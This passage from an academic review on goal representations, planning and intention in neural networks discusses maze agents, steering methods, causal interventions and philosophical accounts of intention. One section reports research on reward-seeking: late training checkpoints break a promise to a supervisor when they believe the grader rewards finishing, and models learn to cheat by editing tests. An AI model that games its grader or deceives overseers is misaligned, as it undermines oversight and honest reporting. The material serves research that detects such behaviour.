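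The most serious objection to Ward's account is that anyone can make a trigger look flexible by dividing behaviour finely enough. For example, a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those count as different behaviours, it distributes oxygen in different ways. Ward suggests that either the purpose of the explanation or the part of the system receiving the state could determine which differences count. She admits that the first reply makes representation depend on what researchers want to explain, and that the second may be circular. The problem seems easier to handle in language models, where writing a line with different words is clearly a different behaviour, but giving the same word a slightly higher probability is not.

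Another objection comes from theories of signalling, on which a signal is more directive the more rigidly it controls the receiver's response. Ward replies that these theories classify signals already taken to be representations. If rigid control were the test for being a representation at all, every heartbeat would count as one. The last objection is that her condition disqualifies many states that neuroscientists call motor commands. Ward accepts this and argues that scientists use the word "represent" too freely.

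### Goals and learning

Ward's account depends only on what a state can do now. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that history matters too. The heart has a function because natural selection favoured hearts that pump blood, but it has no goal. Butlin suggests that a system has a goal only if it has a particular kind of history of learning or selection.

Butlin compares two ways of training a network. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by labelling pictures and then receiving the correct labels. Its labels had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the system faces afterwards, and training credits a reward to the earlier actions that made it possible. A network trained this way on a video game can learn to give up points now to reach a position where more are available. Butlin calls this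 instrumental behaviour and argues that it makes the game-playing network an agent with goals, while AlexNet only performs a function.

By this standard, a language model's initial training on existing text looks more like AlexNet's training, while reinforcement learning on the model's own output has the structure Butlin requires. A model trained only to predict text might therefore contain a state that meets Ward's condition but have no goal in Butlin's sense.

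*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that a component's function comes from how it helps the system do what people design, deploy or use it for, rather than from the component's history. The designers need not know about the component. Roman builders didn't know about the minerals that made their concrete last in seawater, but those minerals still had a function. Likewise, a "rabbit" feature could have the function of helping a model write the poems that users request, although nobody trained the model specifically for that. This account suits the practical aims of interpretability research, but it bases functions on people's purposes, and that alone does not make those purposes the system's goals.

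### Features that promote words

Ward's condition distinguishes goal representations from triggers, which can look alike in a steering experiment. The "around" feature that Jacopin injected into small models is a trigger. Like a motoneuron, it has only one effect, which is to make the model write the word immediately. It does not lead the model to produce the word in another way.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned-word feature for "rabbit" led to the same ending in different poems, through lines worded to suit each one. The effect was specific to that word, since injecting "green" instead changed the ending to match. This is good evidence that the feature can bring about one outcome through different behaviours.

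The evidence would be stronger if the poem stayed the same and only the words leading to the end of the second line changed. Researchers could force that line to open with words that lead away from rabbits, keep the feature active, and see whether the model still ends the line on "rabbit". If it did, the feature would be compensating for an obstacle, as the premotor state does when an object is slippery. If the line ended on another word, the feature might depend on a limited set of familiar phrases.

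### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goal representations in a network of 3.5 million weights. Another group had trained the network by rewarding it for reaching cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, so the training objective alone was not enough to predict where the network would go.

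The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes containing a junction where the way to the cheese split from the way to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, which helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. The network therefore seemed to respond to cheese that was nearby in the picture, even if the path to it was long.

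About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds to the maze. The researchers identified 11 channels by eye in which high values followed the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the move mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

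They also tried setting a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that point in the network, to a high value at a place of their choice. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure this across many target squares, they took the probability of each correct move along the direct path and calculated

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which is an average per step. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, the mean over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. This is only partial control. At 0.647 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without any deviation is about 1.3%, although the network could still arrive after a detour.

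Retargeting worked less well in larger mazes and when the chosen square was further from the path to the top-right corner. Moving real cheese to a square attracted the network more strongly than any of the edits did. The researchers concluded that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese that they had not found.

They also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations for a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner strengthened the network's tendency to go there, but subtracting it did not weaken that tendency. If these vectors set how strongly the network pursued each outcome, adding and subtracting them should both have had an effect, unless the tendency was already at its limit.

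The cheese channels meet Ward's condition fairly well. A high value in one place leads to a step up at one junction and a step right at another, depending on the walls, and moving that value changes where the network ends up. But the channels also resemble an inventory, because they register where the cheese is. If a shopper's map showed the bakery on the wrong street, the shopper would go to the wrong place but still want the same things. Similarly, the edit may have changed what the network registers about the maze but not its goal. This reading fits Mini and colleagues' finding that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as the network not perceiving the cheese.

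Ward allows a state to both carry information and direct behaviour, which probably best describes the maze network's cheese channels. This description also fits the Sokoban network's target-marking channels, which lead to different pushes depending on the boxes and walls. To show that they had changed a goal and not just a belief, researchers would have to make the maze network pursue something else while it still registered the cheese correctly.

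### A language model looking for a square

In the maze study, the researchers could find the relevant activations by looking at them because they were arranged in a grid, which a language model's activations are not. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a maze written out as text and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The input specified the goal, so they could study how the model used that information.

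The model chose good moves less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model did not rely on incidental features such as the goal being at the top. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and then reached the goal.

The model also tended to move towards keys that had no use. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the task in the prompt competes with an association from training, since keys usually help players progress in games. Anyone who inferred the model's goal from its movements alone might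 conclude that the goal was to collect keys.

The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its activations. A small neural-network probe identified the contents of a square correctly about 70% to 75% of the time, while a linear probe was correct only 39% of the time on 11-by-11 mazes. The decoded maps usually marked several squares around the goal as well as the goal itself, and they missed many of the walls. Even in 15-by-15 mazes, though, the best guess for the goal was on average less than two squares from its true position.

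These decoded maps can help distinguish a mistaken belief from the lack of a goal, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right in the maze as the model represents it. On average, 57.9% of the model's inefficient moves were optimal on the decoded map. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because in an open grid a given move is optimal for nearly half of all possible goal positions. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the decoded one, so the maps do not capture all the information the model used.

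Other probes were used to predict the next ten moves. The best one predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. It predicted five moves in a row more accurately from the activations before the reasoning, but was still right only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This suggests that the activations contain some information about a longer path, but not a detailed plan. After the reasoning, the probe may also be detecting what the model has already written.

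The causal evidence is weak. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from mazes where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the move. Replacing all the activations on the maze text is close to giving the model a different maze, so it shows that the model uses its input but does not identify an internal state that directs the model to the goal. The study found that information about the goal can be decoded and that the model's behaviour fits the goal, but it did not find a goal representation in Ward's sense.

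### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a goal that the input does not describe. In reinforcement learning, a program called the grader scores a model's outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. Models of both kinds act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In a reward-seeking model, the training objective would have become something close to a represented goal.

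To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader prefers. They avoided the simpler method of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise it as a test. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the model could not just copy the behaviour.

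Changing beliefs about the grader alone turned out to be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have concluded that users want them too. The documents therefore described two parties with opposite preferences. In one copy of the model, the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and in the other copy the preferences are reversed. The researchers then calculated

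gap = log odds of double quotes (grader prefers double) − log odds of double quotes (grader prefers single).

A positive gap means the model favors the grader, and a negative gap means it favors users. Because the same style appears in both terms of the subtraction, a general preference for double quotation marks cancels out.

Researchers tested the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

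Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a training run without safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The trend was strong on some tasks and uncertain on others.

Another experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

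| Belief from the documents | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

In log odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. When the late model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, it broke its promise at close to its original rate. Most of the difference came from the model keeping its promise more often when it believed the opposite, so its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

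The method also detected a difference in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. Such training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

These results fit the pattern Ward's condition requires. The apparent outcome, the grader's approval, stays the same while the behaviour changes from breaking a promise to keeping it. A fixed habit of finishing tasks could not explain this change. But the method measures behaviour, so it provides evidence that a directive state exists without showing where it is in the model. It also does not show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed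 to absorb or recall the new belief.

Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, and that steering against it during training changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Researchers could test whether this representation directs the model towards the grader's approval by teaching one copy of the model that the grader approves of breaking promises and another that it disapproves, then suppressing the representation in both. If it does direct the model towards approval, the first copy should then break fewer promises and the second should break more.

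## Interventions that separate planning from learned association

An experiment can demonstrate planning in a model only if the rival explanations predict a different result. In the small maze, all three systems went left, and their choices differed only after the experimenter changed a reward or a passage. Researchers can make the same kinds of changes inside a network by editing what it represents.

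In language models, a fourth possible explanation is direct association. A representation of "rabbit" might make "starving" more likely because the two words often occur in the same texts, whether or not "starving" is a good way to reach "rabbit". Checking only whether the earlier words changed would not distinguish this from backward planning.

The table gives six tests and the result each candidate predicts. The "goal" is the represented outcome, such as "rabbit" at the line break, and the "steps" are the words or moves that come before it.

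| Test | Planner | Successor representation | Cached policy | Direct association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the represented goal | Steps change to suit the new goal | Steps change if its stored predictions include the new goal | No change | Words linked to the new goal become likelier, even if they do not lead to it |
| Change what leads to what | Steps change at once | Old steps continue until it experiences the whole new route | Old steps continue | Old words continue |
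| Edit an intermediate step | Earlier steps change if the route no longer works | Earlier steps stay the same | No change | Only words linked to the edited step change |
| Block the goal's direct effect on the output, or everything except that effect | Most of the influence runs through other computation | Most of the influence runs through other computation | The goal has no influence | Most of the influence is direct |
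| Allow more computing time | Can do better on long problems | Little or no gain | No gain | No gain |
| Pair a known goal with a new situation | Finds steps that suit both | Works only if its stored predictions cover the pairing | Repeats the response to the most similar situation | Produces the goal's usual companions in any situation |

If a model adapts when researchers swap its goal, that rules out a cached policy, but a successor representation could still explain the result. To rule that out too, researchers have to change a link or an intermediate step. Giving the model more computing time is the least informative test, because a planner that finishes early doesn't benefit from the extra time.

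A link change has to be taught in isolation. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of this test for people. They first learn two three-item sequences, each ending in a reward. They then see only the second and third items, with the third items swapped between the sequences, and finally choose between the two first items. Because they have never seen a complete new sequence, they can choose correctly only by joining the old first link to the new second one. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that the predicted difference between planning and learned association is in kind, not learning speed.

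The same paper proposes two improved successor representations that could pass the test. One recomputes its predictions from single steps when it has to choose, and the other updates them between choices by replaying past experience. The test would still be right if they passed, because both plan. The first uses the individual links, as the definition of planning requires, and the second plans in advance, like Dyna.

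For the article task, a prompt could describe an invented dialect in which "a" comes before vowels and "an" before consonants. A model that represents "accountant" and works out what has to precede it should write "a", while a model with a stored link would still write "an". The prompt should state the rule without examples, since the model could copy those. Researchers would also have to check that the model can apply the rule to finished phrases, for the same reason they check whether devaluation worked.

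### Interchange interventions

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a formal method. A researcher writes a simple causal model of what the network might be computing and matches each variable in the causal model to a place in the network. The researcher then makes the same change in the causal model and the network and compares their outputs.

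Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z:

x, y → S → output ← z

If a network adds three numbers, one hypothesis is that a particular activation holds S, the sum of the first two. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on (1, 2, 3) but replacing that activation with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6), where S is 9. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. If the activation held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the finished total, the output would be 15, and if the network ignored it, the output would stay at 6. A probe could find S in the activation whether or not the network used it.

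Causal mediation analysis uses the same graph to divide an effect between paths. Switching the whole input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output from 6 to 15, a total effect of 9. Switching only S raises it by 6, which is the indirect effect through S. The other 3 comes through z.

In the article task, the total effect is how much a new job description changes the odds of "an", and the indirect effect is the part of that change that passes through the planned-word features. Hanna and Ameisen found that these features carried only a small share of the influence in their attribution graphs. They think much of the rest comes from features that respond to the need for an article and promote "a" and "an" alike. The planned word could therefore still determine which article the model uses, despite its small share of the influence.

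Researchers usually score interchange interventions by the share of input pairs on which the network does what the causal model predicts. A high score supports the match on those pairs but, as *PLOT* (2026) notes, does not establish that the network implements the causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between variables and activations can be arbitrarily complex. A researcher could therefore use such a mapping to match a planning algorithm to a network that only follows stored responses.

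Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear matches. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this restriction some support, since it reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing such a variable in a non-linear form. But researchers who mostly look for linear representations would be unlikely to find a non-linear one.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

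Steering often pushes activations to values they do not normally reach. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common intervention methods and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. One of these methods adds average differences, as Maar and colleagues did. Grant, Han and colleagues also note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

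A small network in the same paper shows how this can mislead. One of its units computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is at zero for all four. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This raises the unit to 0.5, and the unit alone makes the network answer A. The steering therefore works through a unit that the network never uses to recognise natural inputs of class A.

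Unusual activations do not always matter, because later layers may ignore the unusual part. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm also depends on the claim being made. If the claim is only that a "green" feature can control how Claude ends a line, it doesn't matter whether the feature ever becomes that active by itself, but it does matter if the claim is that Claude normally chooses its endings this way.

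In distributed alignment search, researchers train a direction so that swapping the value along it between two runs gives the output they expect. A further risk is that such a direction can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed. In its toy network, an input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The value h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The pathway through h₂ is dormant because h₂ is always zero, although changing h₂ would change the output.

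Suppose x is 1 in one run and 5 in the other. Swapping along a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally changes the first run's hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should be after a successful swap, even though h₃, which normally carries the signal, has not changed.

The same group reported a real case in GPT-2 small, using sentences where John gives something to someone and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Swapping activations along a learned direction in one MLP layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but swapping the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened it. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the effect fell to 13.5%, which they took as a sign of a dormant pathway.

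Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this last check also rejects good directions. In the toy network, h₃ is the right place to intervene, but removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the output reduces the result of the swap from 5 to 1.8. They also pointed out that the learned directions in GPT-2's MLP layers changed the chosen name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure.

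The objection does show that the check alone cannot settle the question. The comparison with the whole activation is harder to dismiss because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves, the effects of an activation's separate parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way, and training that rewards larger effects will select such parts. On film reviews, a direction trained this way in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as changing the entire review did. Training the direction to match the effect that the network itself produces removed most of the excess in the paper's experiments.

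If a learned direction at the line break redirected more rhymes than the whole activation did, the difference would be weak evidence of a plan. Ma and Rui avoided this problem in Gemma-3-27B by patching in whole activations from a real run.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how readily learned directions come to rely on dormant pathways. They planted pathways in four models with up to 7 billion weights and made sure the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. By switching the pathways off, they identified which successful edits depended on them. On a task that required "he" or "she", when directions were trained with the more easily detectable pathways present, between 81% and 100% of their successful edits depended on those pathways. On a verb agreement task, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%.

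Looking for unusual activations at the edited position did not expose these cases. On the pronoun task, edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. It worked better to limit later neurons to their natural range and measure how much of the effect survived. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard methods relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, and none from whole-activation patching did. But the check caught no more than 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. The low figures for the unmodified models are therefore evidence only against artefacts that depend on individual neurons leaving their natural range.

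An edit can also work because the feature directly affects the output. Jacopin found the same peak at the last position with random features, and Hanna and Ameisen tested for direct effects by freezing other features. The way researchers count successes can hide these direct effects. When Jacopin counted only the Gemma 2 2B lines that did not contain the injected word, 17 lines ended in the new rhyme without steering, and none did with steering.

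### When an edit misses a plan

A transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, as Lindsey and colleagues suggested for the half of their poems in which they found none. Even when a suitable feature exists, the result can depend heavily on which feature is injected and how strongly. In one Qwen3-0.6B test, Jacopin switched to a different feature and raised the target word's probability from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times, though it was still only 0.009. The best steering strength varied from 1 to 25 between test cases. A researcher who tried one feature at one strength could easily have found no effect.

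Whole-activation patching doesn't require choosing a feature or an intervention strength, but it can miss a plan spread over several positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two film reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone in an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as patching every position, because the other word still affected the answer.

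Patching every position in a layer would not solve this problem. It always reproduces the full effect of changing the input, because everything later in the network depends on that layer. In the story experiment, it would change the animal whether the layer already represented a chosen animal or only the prompt that would lead to the choice. Researchers would need to simultaneously patch only the positions that seem to represent the animal.

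Backup mechanisms cause a different kind of false negative. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that normally dormant components can take over when a researcher removes another. If a researcher erased "rabbit" at the line break, the sound of "grab it" might still lead the model to "rabbit" at the end of the line.

An unchanged ending is even harder to interpret if the model plans well, because a good planner should recover from some disturbances. The words in the middle of the line are then more informative than the ending. If Claude still ended the line with "rabbit" but changed the words leading up to it, the erased representation had probably guided the original wording. Erasing an unrelated feature of similar strength would show how much of the change came from disruption alone.

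### How the published cases score

In the next table, "passed" means the test gave the result expected of a planner, and "not run" means no result has been published for the test. The goal swap counts only if researchers changed the representation inside the network.

| Case | Swap goal | Change links | Edit a step | Block effects | More time | New pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Mostly passed |
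| Articles in Qwen3-14B | Partly passed | Not run | Does not apply | Passed | Not run | Unclear |
| Chess in Leela | Not run | Not run | Mixed | Partly passed | Not run | Mixed |
| Sokoban | Not run | Passed | Passed | Not run | Passed | Passed |

Two of Claude's marks come from one experiment, in which researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into poems on other subjects. Qwen and Llama models would score lower than Claude on the goal swap, because patching their line breaks almost never changed the rhyme.

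The result for the articles "a" and "an" is partial because the researchers mostly weakened or strengthened the features for planned words, and swapped one word's features for another's only in the Chinese test. There is no intermediate step to edit between the article and the noun. The steering in children's stories is hard to count as a new pairing because a story can introduce an accountant without using either article.

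In the chess model Leela, editing a step gave mixed results because disrupting the opponent's reply often had little effect. Cutting the attention link between the first and third moves blocked one route for information between them, but the researchers did not isolate the direct effects. Leela also failed in some unfamiliar positions with two mating moves.

The evidence is strongest for Sokoban. The reversed signal at a wall counts as evidence from changing links, and the blocked routes count as evidence from editing a step. Nobody has published a test that changes where the network represents the target while leaving the target in place on the board.

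### The smallest set of tests that would be enough

Calling a mechanism "planning" would be justified if it passed two tests. One swaps the goal while keeping the links, meaning what leads to what, the same. The other changes a link while keeping the goal the same. In each test, the steps must change as the new goal or link requires. Passing the first test shows that the system chooses its steps because of a represented outcome, and passing the second shows that it also chooses them because of what leads to what. Together, the tests cover all three parts of the definition of planning.

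The changed link has to be new to the system. Otherwise the system could have learned a second set of responses, as an imitator in the two-step task could. Where possible, researchers should also swap the goal using activations from a real run, because large multiples of a feature are more likely to activate pathways that the network does not normally use.

The remaining tests are useful, but a system can plan without passing them. It may plan only a single step, finish without extra time, or fail in a situation whose links it has never learned. When researchers can't change the links, blocking effects is the best substitute because it can rule out direct association, though not two stored links in sequence.

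By this standard, the evidence that the Sokoban network plans is nearly complete. It hasn't been tested with a goal swap, but that matters less because researchers have traced in its weights how it extends routes backward from the targets. Claude's rhyming passed a goal swap but hasn't been tested with a link change, and the chess network Leela hasn't been tested with either.

The missing test for couplets could use two invented rules. A prompt would tell Claude that a line ending in an animal must mention a colour, and that a line mentioning a colour must open with "Lo". Neither rule alone links "rabbit" to "Lo". If Claude has chosen "rabbit" at the line break and works back from it, it should open the line with "Lo" without first writing out any reasoning.

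Researchers could then replace "rabbit" with "habit" at the line break, which should make "Lo" much less common. Next, they would leave "rabbit" in place and change only the second rule, so that lines with a colour open with "Hark". A planner should switch to "Hark" on the first attempt. A stored association between "rabbit" and the words that usually accompany it would not produce either change. A failure would count against planning only if Claude could apply both rules correctly to lines that someone else had finished.

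## Whether a planned word amounts to an intention

If Claude passed both tests, its representation of "rabbit" at the line break would belong to a planning mechanism, but that alone wouldn't make the representation an intention. A woman can plan a route to a friend's house before deciding whether to go, when she doesn't yet intend to drive there.

### What an intention does

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) gave an influential account of what the decision adds. He treats intentions as parts of larger plans, which are usually partial. His example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which settles when he will fly but leaves open how he will get to the airport.

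The intention then shapes his later thinking in two ways. He has to work out how to reach the airport, and the intention has to fit with his beliefs and his other intentions. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he plans to meet an old friend then, so the limousine is not an option. Bratman calls this requirement a filter of admissibility. A taxi and a bus after the meeting both pass the filter, and he compares only those two for speed and cost.

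Intentions also resist reconsideration. People form them in advance because they don't have time to decide everything at the moment of acting, and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Constantly reconsidering them would defeat both purposes. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert has to think again if she learns that she can't get in, but not if she hears that the play is even better than she thought. Other news, such as more expensive tickets, might prompt her to reconsider, and whether she does depends mostly on habit. Bratman argues that she can reasonably carry on even if she would have changed her mind had she stopped to think.

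This account does not require a human brain. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used it in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* to sketch an architecture for artificial agents with limited resources.

### Desires and predictions

A person can want chocolate cake and also want to lose weight, but she can't sensibly intend both to eat the cake and to leave it. Someone who works towards two outcomes she knows are incompatible is harder to classify. Suppose a woman applies for two full-time jobs. Each application affects how she spends her week, but she doesn't intend to take both jobs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, Bratman holds that such a person intends only to try for each outcome. He calls the state that directs her efforts a "guiding desire".

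Other philosophers don't treat intention as a separate mental state. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. On that view, an intention to write "rabbit" might require only a state that directs Claude towards that word and a grasp of which words lead to it.

Predicting an action differs from intending it, since people can expect to mispronounce a word without meaning to. People can also act intentionally without believing that they will succeed. Donald Davidson's example is a man who tries to make ten carbon copies as he writes, without knowing whether he is pressing hard enough to mark the last sheet. Some philosophers count intention as a kind of belief, but many of them add that the belief must help bring about the action. The difference between predicting and intending matters for language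 models because they learn to predict text, so a representation of "rabbit" could be just a forecast of how the couplet will end.

Some AI researchers use "intention" much more loosely. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) uses it for the rich internal state that a model reduces to words when it writes. By that definition, every language model has intentions, whether or not it has settled on anything.

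### Williams's two candidates

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, compares language models with the stricter notion in the preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*. The abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, calls the result mixed. Williams uses five marks that philosophers have associated with intentions:

1. Directive function: the state's job is to bring the world into line with its content.
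2. Distant outcomes: the state can concern something far in the future.
3. Abstraction: its content can leave details open, as an intention to find a well-paid job does.
4. Commitment: it settles on one option and resists reconsideration.
5. A role in planning: it calls for means and constrains other intentions.

In the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams describes these as typical features of intentions, not a definition. A state can have some of them and lack others, so there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether a planned word amounts to an intention.

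The first candidate is the function vector, which researchers found by studying tasks that a model has to infer from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model can continue with "down". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. They average each head's output over many prompts for that task and add the averages:

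v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + āₙ,

where āᵢ is the average output of head i. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common and mostly cancels what is specific to one of them, such as the word "up". When researchers add the vector for opposites while a model processes the single word "common", the model answers "rare" without having seen any examples. Other vectors make it translate into Spanish or name a country's capital.

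The second candidate is the output feature, which makes a model more likely to write a particular word. The "rabbit" features in the carrot couplet are examples. The table summarises Williams's verdicts.

| Mark | Function vectors | Output features for rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Met, with doubts | Met, with doubts |
| Distant outcomes | Met over short distances | Met over short distances |
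| Abstraction | Met | Met |
| Commitment | Weak | Weak |
| Role in planning | Little studied | Mostly met |

### Direction, distance and abstraction

If a function is just a causal role, both candidates have a directive function, because adding either one changes what a model writes. If a function depends on a history of selection, as the heart's does, they may not have one. A model trained only to predict existing text writes nothing during that training, so the training may not have selected for its ability to steer its own writing. Williams concludes that this stricter sense of function may fit some language models but not others.

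Williams also points out that these states can be active while a model is still reading its prompt, when it has no writing to direct. This is a difficulty for the couplet. Because a model cannot attend to later text, the activation at the line break is the same whether Claude or a person writes the second line. If a person writes it, "rabbit" is at most a forecast of how someone else will end the line. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the activation alone whether it is a forecast or an intention, and have to look at how later computation uses it. That computation might differ between the two cases, since *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models have some ability to recall their earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they have read.

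In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe evidence of planning at least ten tokens ahead. That is enough for a line of verse, but much shorter than the span of an intention to retire at 65. The short range doesn't disqualify either candidate, because people also form intentions they carry out at once, such as clicking their fingers.

Both candidates also seem abstract, since neither the vector for opposites nor the features for a rhyming sound specify a particular word. But later research weakens the case for function vectors. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Other attention heads represented the concept more consistently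 across formats, but vectors made from those heads steered the models less strongly in familiar formats.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) similarly found that examples and written instructions produce function vectors that rely on different parts of a model. A person who intends to give the opposite of each word has the same intention whether she learned the task from examples or from instructions, but a function vector may represent something closer to "give the opposite in this kind of exercise".

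### A role in planning

Almost all the evidence that either candidate has a role in planning comes from rhymes, where the "rabbit" features also affect earlier words. Features for the rhyming sound promote "rabbit" and "habit", which Williams compares to the way an intention requires means to carry it out. It also resembles filling in a partial plan, as when someone who has decided to fly on Sunday later picks a flight.

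There is less evidence that a planned word filters out alternatives. An intention to end on "rabbit" should rule out other endings, but "habit" stays active alongside it. For function vectors, the question is mostly unexplored. Todd and colleagues found that adding two vectors can sometimes trigger a more complex task, but this doesn't show that one vector requires or excludes another.

### The rhyme word that loses

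Williams considers commitment the weakest of the five marks. "Rabbit" and "habit" are active together at the line break, and on Williams's reading both influence the words that follow. The model also outputs probabilities, so it might finish the same poem with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and with other words in the rest. By contrast, a person who has decided to spend her holiday in Denmark doesn't also intend to spend it in Thailand. Williams suspects the problem is fundamental, because these networks always have many features active at once and can perform well by biasing their output without settling on one option.

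The variation between runs is weak evidence about whether the network is committed to an ending. If researchers set the software that picks each word to always take the most probable one, the endings would stop varying, but the network would be no more committed than before.

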